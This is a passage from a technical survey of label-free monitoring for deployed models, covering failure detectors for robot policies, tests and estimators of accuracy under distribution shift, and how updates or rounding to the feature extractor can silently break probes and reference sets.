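At each step, the probe averages the activations for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then joins the three averages into a vector of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM processes the vectors so far, and a small network turns its state into a score between 0 and 1. Two further outputs predict the type of failure and match a description of the current action, but neither consistently improved detection. The probe takes 0.12 milliseconds per step, compared with 54 milliseconds for a call to GR00T.

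The researchers used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to label the failure onset from video for about one cent per failed run. They then compared four ways of labelling the steps of a failed run. "Window" means roughly the last 2.4 seconds before the onset.

| Labelling | Before the window | In the window | After the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | Failure | Failure | Left out |
| Onset | Success | Failure | Left out |
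| Post-onset | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Trajectory, as in SAFE | Failure | Failure | Failure |

All four label every step of a successful run as a success. VLA-TUG uses pre-onset labels. Podolinsky and colleagues reason that a probe trained on later steps learns what a failed scene looks like, such as an object lying on the floor, rather than what leads up to the failure.

### Early detection on new tasks, signatures and skills

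The main tests use 218 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-X benchmark and hold out tasks in three ways. The *new-task* split holds out individual tasks. The *new-signature* split holds out combinations of skill, object type, spatial relation, landmark and task length, although each part may be familiar. The *new-skill* split holds out each of eight skills in turn, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects.

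The score is the percentage of failures a detector flags at or before onset, averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100. An uninformative one flags failed and successful runs equally often, so it would score about 20, the average false-positive rate, even if all its alarms came in time.

| Method | New task: seen / unseen | New signature: seen / unseen | New skill: seen / unseen |
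|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TUG | 67.9 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 47.0 | 67.8 / 39.0 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 64.6 / 40.4 | 64.7 / 41.2 | 62.5 / 30.1 |
| SAFE, running sum | 59.3 / 42.3 | 53.7 / 46.2 | 56.8 / 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6 / 30.6 | 64.4 / 22.3 | 71.2 / 15.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 70.5 / 28.5 | 65.4 / 19.7 | 68.5 / 19.0 |

Mahalanobis distance is the best method in the table on seen skills and the worst on unseen ones, where its result of 15.9 is below that of an uninformative detector. As in the SAFE comparison, the score is the distance to successful steps minus the distance to failed ones. Activations from a new skill may be far from both groups. If so, the score mostly reflects which old tasks they resemble.

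VLA-TUG keeps more of its accuracy but still loses over 40% of its score on unseen skills. Its "up to 30%" improvement over the strongest learned baseline is relative, a rise of 8.9 points from 30.1 to 39.0. The gain is specific to new skills. The running-sum version of SAFE is slightly ahead on new tasks and within a point of VLA-TUG on new signatures. Scores also vary a good deal between new skills, with standard deviations of 7.0 for VLA-TUG and 8.5 for the LSTM version of SAFE.

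The choice of labels made a large difference on unseen skills. The same network scored 39.0 with pre-onset labels, 25.5 with onset labels, 21.6 with trajectory labels and 17.0 with post-onset labels. But labelling cannot fully explain the lead over SAFE, because SAFE's LSTM also uses trajectory labels and scored 30.1. The labels mattered much less on unseen tasks in LIBERO-10 with occluded images, and with π0.5 the trajectory labels did slightly better.

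Pre-onset labels mark even the first step of a failed run as a failure, before the robot has done anything wrong. The probe may therefore learn which scenes and instructions tend to go badly, the same problem of task difficulty that affected the monitors for programming agents. The measure also gives full credit for an alarm at the first step. Holding out whole skills does not settle whether the probe has learned task difficulty, but the real-robot data, with about 50 runs of each of eight tasks, would allow a within-task comparison.

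The probe predicted the failure type only a little better than a simple guess. On unseen skills, its balanced accuracy was 20.3%, compared with 14.3% for always naming the most common type. The right type was among its top three predictions 56% of the time, compared with 39% for the three most common types. Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate the alarm to limit both false alarms and missed failures, and they show individual runs in which pausing the robot and nudging its arm led to success. They did not measure how often such corrections work.

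### Tri-Info: signals that carry over between policies

A probe fitted to one policy's activations may be useless for another policy, whose coordinates mean something else. Yang and colleagues therefore compute three quantities that are defined in the same way for every policy. Over a sliding window of 30 steps, with A for the action, A′ for the next action, and S and S′ for the state before and after the action, Tri-Info estimates:

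- H(A), the entropy of the actions, which measures how varied they are.
- I(A; A′) = H(A′) − H(A′ | A), which measures how well one action predicts the next.
- I(S, S′; A), which measures how much the change of state reveals about the action.

Imagine a robot that can only move left or right. If it alternates, H(A) is 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and so is I(A; A′), because each move determines the next. If it keeps moving left, both are 0. If it moves at random, H(A) is still 0.69, but I(A; A′) is 0. When the robot alternates or moves at random, the third quantity is 0.69 if the camera view shifts with each move, since the shift reveals the direction, and 0 if nothing in the scene responds.

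Real actions and states are long vectors, so Yang and colleagues compress each to seven numbers and estimate the three quantities from distances between neighbouring points. A window has only 29 samples, and consecutive samples are similar, so the estimates are rough. The detector therefore uses how the estimates change over time instead of their absolute values.

Three kinds of failure move the signals in different ways:

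| Failure | What the robot does | Signals that change |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stalls | H(A) falls, I(A; A′) falls |
| Drift | Leaves its goal and moves erratically | H(A) rises, I(A; A′) falls |
| Phantom grasp | Acts as if it held an object that it never gripped | I(S, S′; A) falls, I(A; A′) falls |

The evidence comes from 20 annotated failures of each kind, aligned at the moment of the alarm and compared with successful runs at the same stage. Some change at that moment is expected because these signals trigger the alarm. The contrast between freezing and drifting is more convincing, because the alarm alone would not explain why entropy falls in one and rises in the other.

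The detector passes each signal through its own small recurrent network and averages the three outputs. On the policies and tasks used for fitting, its mean balanced accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for SAFE, with each score averaged over ten points in the run. SAFE had a clearly better AUROC, at 0.91 against 0.82.

Tri-Info's advantage appears when the policy or the robot changes. The table gives the balanced accuracy reached without any new outcome labels. LIBERO is the simulated setting, and ACT is a different kind of robot policy.

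| Fitted on | Tested on | Tri-Info | SAFE | SAFE on compressed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | π0.5, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | π0.5, real robot putting a block in a cup | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | ACT, real robot placing a cup on a plate | 0.82 | Cannot run | 0.58 |

SAFE cannot run in the last row because the two policies' activations have different lengths, so Yang and colleagues also tested it on the seven-number compression, which they refit to unlabelled runs from each new setting. On the block task, this version ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.86 against Tri-Info's 0.81, but the threshold from simulation classified them poorly, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. Some of Tri-Info's advantage therefore comes from a threshold that carries over better to new settings.

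Tri-Info also depends less on internal activations than the other monitors. Using only executed actions and joint positions, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.880 in the two LIBERO settings, compared with 0.881 for the full version. Averaged over the transfers to π0.5 and the ACT robot, the restricted version scored 0.794, compared with 0.865 for the full version. Someone who cannot read a policy's activations could still use the method, but with lower accuracy when the setting changes.

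There is less evidence that the detector's alarms come early enough. At its strictest setting in one test, it flagged 96% of failed runs and 9% of successful ones, and the first alarm came 16% of the way through the run on average. Without labels for when each failure began, we can't tell how many of those alarms came before the mistake. In one real-robot run, the score rose shortly before the cup nearly tipped over, but a single run is little evidence of how often this happens.

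### Labels needed and accuracy lost

| Method | Labels used in fitting | What happens in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successful runs only | On real robots, thresholds from normal runs often flag successes |
| SAFE, LSTM | One outcome per run | AUROC falls from 0.823 to 0.770 on new tasks, and early detection from 62.5 to 30.1 on new skills |
| OpenVLA probe | Outcomes and failure times | AUROC falls from 0.972 to 0.689 under camera jitter, with no test on new tasks |
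| VLA-TUG | Outcomes, failure times and failure types | Early detection falls from 67.8 to 39.0 on new skills |
| Tri-Info | One outcome per run, plus unlabelled runs from the new setting | Balanced accuracy is 0.70 to 0.90 on new policies and robots |

SAFE seems to lose little on new tasks in one study and about half its score in the other. Harder test tasks are probably not the main reason, because both studies included a test with three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks held out, and in the second study the early-detection score of SAFE's LSTM still fell from 75.5 to 34.9 on that test with π0.5. The studies used different policies and images, but they also measured performance differently. AUROC over a whole run gives credit for alarms raised after the failure, which an early-detection score is meant to avoid. A stalled arm or an empty gripper may look much the same in many tasks, while the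 signs that precede a mistake may be more specific to the task. If so, a monitor can recognise failed runs of a new task but give little warning before the failure.

Failure times are easy to add once a developer has recordings of failed runs, so most of the effort goes into obtaining the failures. Podolinsky and colleagues had 1,258 failed runs from LIBERO-X but only 254 from their real robot. When they held out one real task at a time, VLA-TUG scored 25.8 on early detection and SAFE's LSTM scored 25.1, not far above the 20 of an uninformative detector. Moving every failure time one second later put SAFE ahead.

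## Judging a whole batch of unlabelled data

The monitors described so far score one answer, one step or one run. Someone who runs a classifier on thousands of inputs may instead want to know whether its accuracy has fallen on incoming data. If a hospital model drops from 90% accuracy to 80%, the hospital can decide to retrain it without knowing which patients it got wrong. A batch can also reveal changes that a single case cannot. A confidence of 0.7 is unremarkable for one patient, but a fall in average confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 over 500 patients shows that something has changed.

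The operator wants to know whether

accuracy on the new batch ≥ accuracy on the old test set − m,

where m is the largest drop the operator will accept. Labels give the accuracy on the old test set. The accuracy on the new batch has to come from an estimate, and every estimate relies on some assumption about the shift, because unlabelled data alone do not determine accuracy.

### Tests that detect any shift

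An older approach tests for any change in the data. It uses a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. Pouget and colleagues cite Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton's *Failing Loudly* (2019) as early work that applied such tests to a classifier's confidence.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 30% of the old cases and 45% of the new ones have a confidence below 0.8, and the gap is no larger at any other value. The test statistic is then 0.15. With n old and k new cases, the test rejects "no change" at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds about

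1.36 √((n + k)/(nk)).

With 1,000 old cases, this limit is 0.20 for a batch of 50 and 0.06 for a batch of 1,000, so only the larger batch triggers an alarm. With 100,000 old cases and a batch of 100,000, the limit is 0.006, so a difference of less than one percentage point can trigger an alarm.

More data makes the test more sensitive to every change, harmful or not. If a new camera makes all pictures slightly brighter, a system that tests large batches will raise an alarm on every batch, even if the classifier is as accurate as before.

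### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An accuracy estimator tries to measure the drop itself. Garg and colleagues call theirs *average thresholded confidence*, and it has two steps:

1. On labelled development data, find the threshold at which the share of cases with lower confidence equals the model's error rate.
2. On the new batch, count the share of cases above that threshold. This share is the estimated accuracy.

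Take ten cases from each source, sorted by confidence:

| Data | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| New | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

If the model got seven of the old cases right, three must fall below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.75 works. Five of the new cases are above it, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. Using the average confidence of the new cases as the estimate would give 73%.

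The three old cases below the threshold need not be the three errors, because the method matches only the totals. Garg and colleagues prove that matching the totals can still give the right error rate on new data, in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one. Suppose a bird classifier makes no errors on pictures with the usual background but gets 40% of those with an unusual background wrong. If 10% of the old pictures have an unusual background, the error rate is 4%, so the threshold is set to put 4% of the old pictures below it. If those pictures all have an unusual background, they make up 40% of that group. If half of the new pictures have an unusual background, 20% of all new pictures fall below the threshold, and the true error rate is also 20%.

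The estimate fails if the pictures within the group change. In the theoretical model, it is too high when the reliable feature gets weaker.

The threshold helped a great deal on some datasets and little on others. For satellite images from new years and regions, average confidence was off by 12.8 percentage points, while the thresholded version, applied to the entropy of the outputs, was off by 2.7. For microscope images of cells from new experiments, the errors were 4.8 and 4.5 points. For both methods, the researchers first rescaled the confidences using the old labelled data.

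### Adding the spread of predictions

Some of a classifier's confident errors can be detected only by looking at a whole batch. If fog makes it label nearly every picture a ship, each prediction may have high confidence, but the lack of variety suggests a problem. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve scores that use confidence, the spread of predictions over classes (*dispersity*), or both.

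The best score overall was the *nuclear norm*. Write the model's probabilities as a matrix with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and Deng and colleagues divide it by √(n × min(n, k)). For four inputs and two classes:

- If the model is certain every time and puts two inputs in each class, the score is 1.
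- If it is certain every time but puts all four in the same class, the score is 0.71.
- If it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 every time, the score is 0.50.

R² measures how well a straight-line fit to each score explains a model's true accuracy across many shifted test sets, where 1 is a perfect fit. Averaged over four groups of datasets, R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.891 for thresholded confidence. The gap was widest for ConvNeXt, an image classifier, on corrupted ImageNet pictures, where R² was 0.967 for the nuclear norm and 0.409 for thresholded confidence. Thresholded confidence was slightly ahead on average on corruptions that take scene depth into account.

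Even when R² is high, the developer has to fit the line on labelled shifted data, such as artificially corrupted copies of the test set, to convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate. The developer also has to assume that real shifts fall on the same line. This mostly held for the images that Deng and colleagues collected from other sources.

The spread of predictions is also misleading when the classes are unequally common. In a hospital where 4% of patients die within two weeks, a good mortality model should put nearly everyone in the same class. The combined scores became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but average confidence still tracked accuracy.

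### Adding a second model

A second model can supply evidence that the deployed one lacks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, a method that uses CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches pictures with text. FRAP rescales CLIP's scores so that its probabilities on the new batch resemble those of the deployed classifier. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each picture, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the classifier's prediction agrees with this average. Like Garg and colleagues' method, it uses a threshold from labelled development data to estimate the error rate from these agreement scores.

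Across 18 combinations of dataset and shift, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.53 points on average. The next-best method, which uses optimal transport, was off by 6.72. FRAP had the lowest error on six of the 18. Tests with other sources for the second opinion make its contribution look smaller:

| Second opinion | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| None (thresholded confidence) | 8.45 |
| Random probabilities | 8.10 |
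| CLIP, with rescaling learned on the new batch | 6.53 |
| CLIP, with fixed rescaling | 6.61 |
| SigLIP, a similar model, with learned rescaling | 7.32 |
| SigLIP, with fixed rescaling | 5.65 |
| CLIP's answers treated as the true labels | 10.32 |

Replacing CLIP with random numbers made the results only 1.6 points worse, and they were still no worse than those from thresholded confidence. The learned rescaling, a central part of the method, made the results with SigLIP worse. CLIP seems to contribute something, but it is hard to know in advance which second model and scaling will work best.

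A method's error also depends heavily on the classifier. On natural shifts of CIFAR-10, thresholded confidence with entropy was off by 2.85 points in tests by Garg and colleagues and by 12.67 points in tests by Li and colleagues, who included networks saved at different stages of training.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, address the harder task of evaluating a newly released model that has no estimator yet. Their MetaEvaluator learns from a pool of reference models whose true accuracies on many shifted datasets are known. Each training example pairs a description of the shift in the data or in the model's confidence with the resulting accuracy. Most of the evaluator is the same for all models, and a small vector adapts it to each one. Pham and colleagues apply the method to image classifiers and to models that translate questions into database queries. It needs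 labels for the reference models instead of the new one, and it assumes that the new model loses accuracy in much the same way as they did.

An average error of six points may be small enough for choosing between models, but it is too large for reliably detecting a three-point drop.

### The suitability filter

Pouget and colleagues' suitability filter gives a yes-or-no answer to the operator's question instead of an exact accuracy. They distinguish the *provider*, who trained the classifier and has labelled data, from the *user*, who has an unlabelled batch. The two can be the same organisation.

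The filter computes twelve signals for each input, all from the classifier's outputs. They include the highest probability, the entropy, the gap between the two highest class scores (*logits*), and the "energy", which is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. A logistic regression combines them into an estimated probability that the classifier is right,

p(x) = σ(w · s(x) + b),

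where s(x) is the vector of signals. The provider fits w and b on labelled data that played no part in training the classifier and that are also separate from the test set.

The average of p(x) over a dataset is its estimated accuracy. Let μ_test and μ_new be the true means of p(x) for the test and user populations. The filter runs a *non-inferiority test*, a method from clinical trials, with the hypotheses

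H₀: μ_new < μ_test − m,
H₁: μ_new ≥ μ_test − m.

Unlike an ordinary test, which starts by assuming that nothing has changed, the filter's test starts by assuming that accuracy has dropped too far. If the batch provides enough evidence against this assumption, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean that the model is failing or that the batch is too small.

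The test statistic is

t = (average p on the new batch + m − average p on the test set) / √(v_new/n_new + v_test/n_test),

where v is the variance of p(x) in each dataset and n is its size. Suppose the averages are 0.60 on the new batch and 0.62 on the test set, the standard deviation is 0.25 in both, the margin is 0.05 and the test set has 1,000 cases. With 1,000 new cases, t is 2.7, well above the 1.65 needed at the 5% level, so the model is suitable. With 50 new cases, t is 0.8 and the result is inconclusive.

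### Results on satellite images

The most detailed results come from FMoW-WILDS, a set of satellite images with 62 types of building and land use. Pouget and colleagues trained a classifier on older images and divided the remaining data by year and region into 16 batches from the original period and 30 from later years. They set the margin to zero, so any drop in accuracy made a model unsuitable. They call it a "false positive" when the filter approves an unsuitable model, which would usually be called a missed alarm.

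| | Original period | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 81.8% | 91.9% |
| Unsuitable cases approved | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.969 | 0.965 |

The filter never approved the model when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and approved it at least 80% of the time when accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. Most of the wrong decisions were on batches where accuracy had changed by less than 3 points, and they were usually refusals to approve a suitable model.

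The perfect record on larger drops comes from 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, but the experiments are far from independent. They reuse the same 46 batches with three versions of one classifier and different choices of fitting and test data. Many of the batches also overlap. For example, one contains all images from 2016 and another contains the European images from that year.

Energy alone did about as well as all twelve signals together on later years, with 91.9% correct decisions. With only the standard deviation of the logits, the framework approved 81% of unsuitable cases. The framework can use any signal that can be computed for a single input and helps predict correctness, so a provider with access to activations could add a distance score or an error probe. Pouget and colleagues tested only output signals, so it is unknown how much internal features would add.

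The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if p(x) is as well calibrated on the new data as on the old, or if the provider knows the difference in calibration and corrects for it. On the later satellite images, the filter often overestimated accuracy. This rarely changed the decision when accuracy had fallen sharply, because the overestimate grew more slowly than the drop.

### D3M: disagreement over a batch

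In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) build the monitor into the classifier. Their method, D3M, replaces the last layer with a Bayesian one. An ordinary last layer turns the extracted features into one score per class. The Bayesian layer instead produces a bell curve of possible scores for each class, so the developer can draw many versions of the classifier's answers from the same features.

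1. **Train.** Train the feature extractor and the Bayesian layer on labelled data. The deployed model's answer is the class with the highest probability averaged over draws.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a random batch of unlabelled normal inputs that the model was not trained on. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers to the batch and record, for each set, the share of answers that differ from the deployed model's. Keep the highest share, the *maximum disagreement rate*. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
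3. **Deploy.** Compute the maximum disagreement rate for a new batch in the same way. Raise an alarm if it reaches the level that a share α of the normal batches exceeded.

For example, if the alternative sets differ from the deployed model on at most two inputs in a batch of five, the maximum disagreement rate is 0.4.

In deployment, the method needs only the model and the 1,000 stored rates. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the training data and retrains a network for each new batch. Not needing the training data is an advantage for hospitals, which may not be allowed to keep patient records next to a deployed model.

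The theory behind D3M involves a single alternative classifier that does well on the old data but disagrees with the deployed model on the new batch. The implementation departs from this by drawing the scores for each input independently. If each answer in a batch of 50 has a 10% chance of differing, the highest of 5,000 disagreement counts will typically be about 14; if the chance is 20%, it will be about 21. The maximum therefore mostly reflects how uncertain the model is on average, so D3M will probably miss errors that the model makes with confidence. The proofs also assume that the correct label for each input has not changed.

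### How often D3M detects a drop

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The first is heart disease data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The second is CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. The third is Camelyon17, which has images of lymph node tissue from a new hospital. Only the Camelyon17 model used a frozen feature extractor. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm and, for D3M, the standard deviation over ten runs. The target false-positive rate was 10%.

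| Batch size | Heart disease: D3M / Detectron | CIFAR-10.1: D3M / Detectron | Camelyon17: D3M / Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 ± 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 ± 0.10 / 0.37 | 0.89 ± 0.20 / 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.25 ± 0.28 / 0.57 | 0.45 ± 0.10 / 0.54 | 0.93 ± 0.05 / 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.69 ± 0.33 / 0.82 | 0.74 ± 0.12 / 0.83 | 0.99 ± 0.02 / 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.93 ± 0.10 / – | 0.91 ± 0.11 / – | 1.00 / – |
| 200 | 0.99 ± 0.01 / – | 0.99 ± 0.01 / – | 1.00 / – |

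Detectron outperforms D3M in most of the direct comparisons, so the main argument for D3M is that it is easier to run. Tests for any shift were much less consistent. One such test, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, detected 98% of heart disease batches of 50 but only 4% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, which is below the target false-positive rate. The CIFAR-10.1 photographs look almost the same as the old ones, yet models make more errors on them.

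The results varied a lot between runs. On heart disease data, detection even fell when the batch size grew from 10 to 20. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than the other methods and sensitive to its settings, and attribute the noise to its several layers of approximation.

The way they selected runs and settings also affects the numbers. They counted only runs with a false-positive rate below 10% on fresh normal data, a check that an operator can also apply because it needs no labels. But they also chose the settings that gave the highest detection rates, which requires examples of the harmful shift. Detection rates are likely to be lower for a shift that nobody has seen before.

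The hospital data test for both false alarms and missed drops in performance. They cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the model on earlier patients and evaluated it every half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, D3M raised few false alarms, while the shift tests raised more. In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell as the share of older patients rose, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives. The two groups differed greatly, since 0.8% of the younger patients died, compared with 7.8% of the older ones.

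### Batch size and delay

A larger batch gives a more reliable answer but takes longer to fill. If a clinic sees 40 patients a week, a batch of 200 takes five weeks. If the shift starts halfway through, the normal cases in the first half also dilute the signal.

A monitor can still detect a lasting shift sooner with small batches, because it tests more often. The following figures use D3M's average detection rates on CIFAR-10.1 and assume independent batches and a false-positive rate of exactly 10%.

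| Batch size | Average number of shifted images before an alarm | False alarms per 1,000 normal images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 50 | 68 | 2 |
| 200 | 202 | 0.5 |

Batches of 10 raise the alarm eight times as early as batches of 200 but produce 20 times as many false alarms. The better choice depends on how quickly errors do harm and how much work each alarm causes.

### A failing group inside a healthy average

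Average accuracy can hide a serious failure in a small group. If a group makes up a share g of the batch and its accuracy falls by d, overall accuracy falls by g × d. A 30-point drop for 2% of patients lowers the average by 0.6 points, which no method described here would reliably detect.

In the satellite images from 2016 and 2017, for example, the classifier was right on 33.5% of African images and about 56% of the rest. African images made up 12% of the total, so overall accuracy was about 54%. If a provider had promised 56% with a margin of 3 points, the model would have qualified as suitable even though it got about two out of three African images wrong.

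Testing each region separately could remedy this, but each regional batch is smaller and so more likely to give an inconclusive result. Separate tests also work only for groups that someone has thought to define. Pouget and colleagues mention *multicalibration*, a way of fitting p(x) so that it is accurate for many subgroups at once, provided those subgroups occur in the provider's data. They do not recommend the filter where each individual decision has to be safe.

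### What a few labels add

An operator who can pay for some labels can use them to check the estimator as well as the model. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from the user from time to time and computing

Δ = average estimated correctness − actual accuracy

for this sample (Δ_new) and for the test set (Δ_test). The corrected margin is

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_new.

Suppose the filter estimates the model's accuracy at 63% on the test set and 60% on the user's sample, when the true figures are 62% and 54%. With m = 0.05, the corrected margin is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.06 = 0. The model can now pass only if its estimated accuracy is at least as high on the user's sample as on the test set. It is three points lower, so the model does not pass. Without the correction it could have passed, even though its true accuracy fell by 8 points. Pouget and colleagues did not use this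 correction in their main experiments.

If accuracy is about 60%, labelling 100 randomly chosen cases measures it to within about 10 points either way, at 95% confidence. Combining these labels with the estimator can narrow that margin. The operator averages p(x) over the whole unlabelled batch and subtracts Δ_new. If half the cases have a 90% chance of being right, the other half have a 30% chance, and p(x) reflects this, the margin falls to about 8 points, roughly what 160 labels alone would give. If p(x) is too optimistic on the new data, subtracting Δ_new also removes that bias on average.

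The labelled cases give a fair estimate of the model's accuracy only if they are a random sample of the batch. If easy cases are labelled first, the model will look more accurate than it is. Even a random sample gives little information about small groups. Of 100 randomly chosen satellite images, about 12 would be from Africa, and the accuracy estimate for them could be off by 27 percentage points. Labelling 100 images from Africa would reduce this to about 9 points.

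## When the feature extractor itself changes

Batch tests check for changes in the incoming data, but a monitor can also fail when the data stay the same and the network that produces its features changes. A feature extractor is no longer frozen once developers release a new version, fine-tune it on new examples, store its weights in fewer bits to save memory (*quantisation*), or move it to different hardware or software.

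A probe's weights depend on what each coordinate of the activation means. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, the first is high when the model is about to make an error, and the probe reads only that one. An update then swaps the two coordinates and adjusts the later layers to match, so the model gives the same answers as before. The probe now reads the wrong coordinate, and its score no longer has anything to do with errors. The monitor doesn't raise an error message, because the vector still has the right length. A reference set goes out of date in the same way.

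### Rounding and number formats

Serving conditions can change a model's activations even when its weights stay the same. Processors add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and each order rounds differently. Khatri (2026) found in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* that changing the batch size in bf16, a common 16-bit format, typically moved the activations of three language models by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length.

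Rounding differences between runs had little effect on probes for sentiment and spam. On the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed. On text the model was generating, rounding sometimes changed a word, after which the two runs contained different text. In those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the text stayed the same. Nearest-neighbour scores are more sensitive to rounding, because it can change which stored cases are nearest.

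One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in fp16 (another 16-bit format), failed completely because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold and became "not a number" values. Comparing such a value with a threshold normally returns "false", so a monitor that raises an alarm when s(h) ≥ t would never raise one.

### Geometric stability

One way to look for damage is to check how a set of texts is arranged in activation space. Raju's measure of geometric stability, Shesha, randomly splits the coordinates into two halves, ranks the cosine distances between pairs of texts in each half, and correlates the two rankings. For example, four texts give six pairs. If the six distances are in the same order in both halves, the correlation is 1. If the only difference is that the two closest pairs are swapped, it is 0.94.

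*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), the most widely used similarity measure, instead compares two representations of the same texts. With X and Y as the two tables of activations, after subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Directions with a large variance dominate this ratio. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a thousand others have a variance of 1. The large direction contributes 100² = 10,000 to the denominator and all the others together contribute 1,000. An update could replace everything in those thousand directions and CKA would still be about 0.91.

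Raju demonstrated the difference by deleting the directions of largest variance. CKA with the original fell below 0.4 after one deletion, while Shesha stayed above 0.4 until 26 were deleted. Across 2,463 configurations of encoders from seven fields, the correlation between the two measures was −0.01, but this depends on the mix of configurations. The correlation was 0.76 for random transformations and −0.47 for compressed representations, and the two groups nearly cancelled out.

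### What the drift scores predict

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average drift was 25.1% measured by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. For Llama models, it was 34.0% by Shesha and 6.5% by CKA. Raju did not relate these drift values to any outcome, so Shesha's larger values are not evidence that it detects harm better than CKA.

Unlike the stability measure, the drift score compares the old model's distances with the new model's and does not split the coordinates. Raju attributes Shesha's sensitivity to rotations of the activations being able to change it, which is true of the stability measure but not of the drift score, because a rotation leaves the cosine distances between whole activations unchanged. An update that only rotated the activations would therefore have a drift score of zero, even though it could ruin a fixed probe.

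Raju tested the scores against the accuracy of sentiment classification after deliberately damaging the models. With random noise added to 26 embedding models, the correlation with lost accuracy was 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes distance, which measures the difference left between two sets of features after rotating one to best match the other. The three correlations were just as close to one another on 15 language models damaged by noise, quantisation or changes to the weights. Raju measured accuracy by cross-validation, which normally means fitting a new classifier to the damaged features, so the test probably measured how much information the features had lost and not whether a probe trained before the damage would fail.

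With the alarm set at 5% drift, Shesha fired before CKA in 19 of 26 models and tied in the rest, but a fixed percentage favours whichever score gives larger numbers. The AUROCs for detecting harmful weight changes, which don't depend on a fixed threshold, were nearly equal at 0.990 for Shesha, 0.987 for CKA and 0.988 for Procrustes. Procrustes raised many more false alarms at 5%, although the paper reports the rates as 44% against 7.3% in the text and 38.7% against 6.5% in a chart.

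### A simulated collapse and its geometry

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reported that a tiny drift in the embeddings can break a safety classifier. They used a Qwen model to embed 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and scaled each embedding to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on these embeddings, then simulated a model update by perturbing the test embeddings, without updating the model itself.

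With noise of σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8.

The abstract equates this noise with a turn of about 1°, but the formulas in the appendix give a much larger angle. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and then rescale the result to length 1. With 896 coordinates, the length of the noise is about

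σ√d = 0.02 × √896 = 0.60.

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by arctan 0.60, or 31°. The appendix's signal-to-noise calculation also uses dσ², the square of the noise's length.

A 1° change in direction is consistent only with a variant that adds the same vector, of length 0.02, to every embedding. Adding this vector shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so it should barely affect AUROC. But Sahoo and colleagues report an AUROC near 0.5 at maximum strength for every kind of drift they tried, which is hard to reconcile with that formula.

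The experiment therefore shows that noise 60% as long as the embedding breaks a classifier, not that a 1° change does. At σ = 0.01, which already turns the embedding by about 17°, AUROC fell by less than 5%. The noise also may not resemble real updates, a limitation acknowledged in the appendix. Independent noise destroys information about each text, whereas a real update changes the activations systematically, and a new probe can often use the changed activations.

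A batch monitor could also detect the failure. Confidence in a two-class problem lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25, and the average over 100 comments has a standard error of at most 0.025. A fall of 0.12 in that average is almost five times the largest possible standard error.

### Probes after real updates

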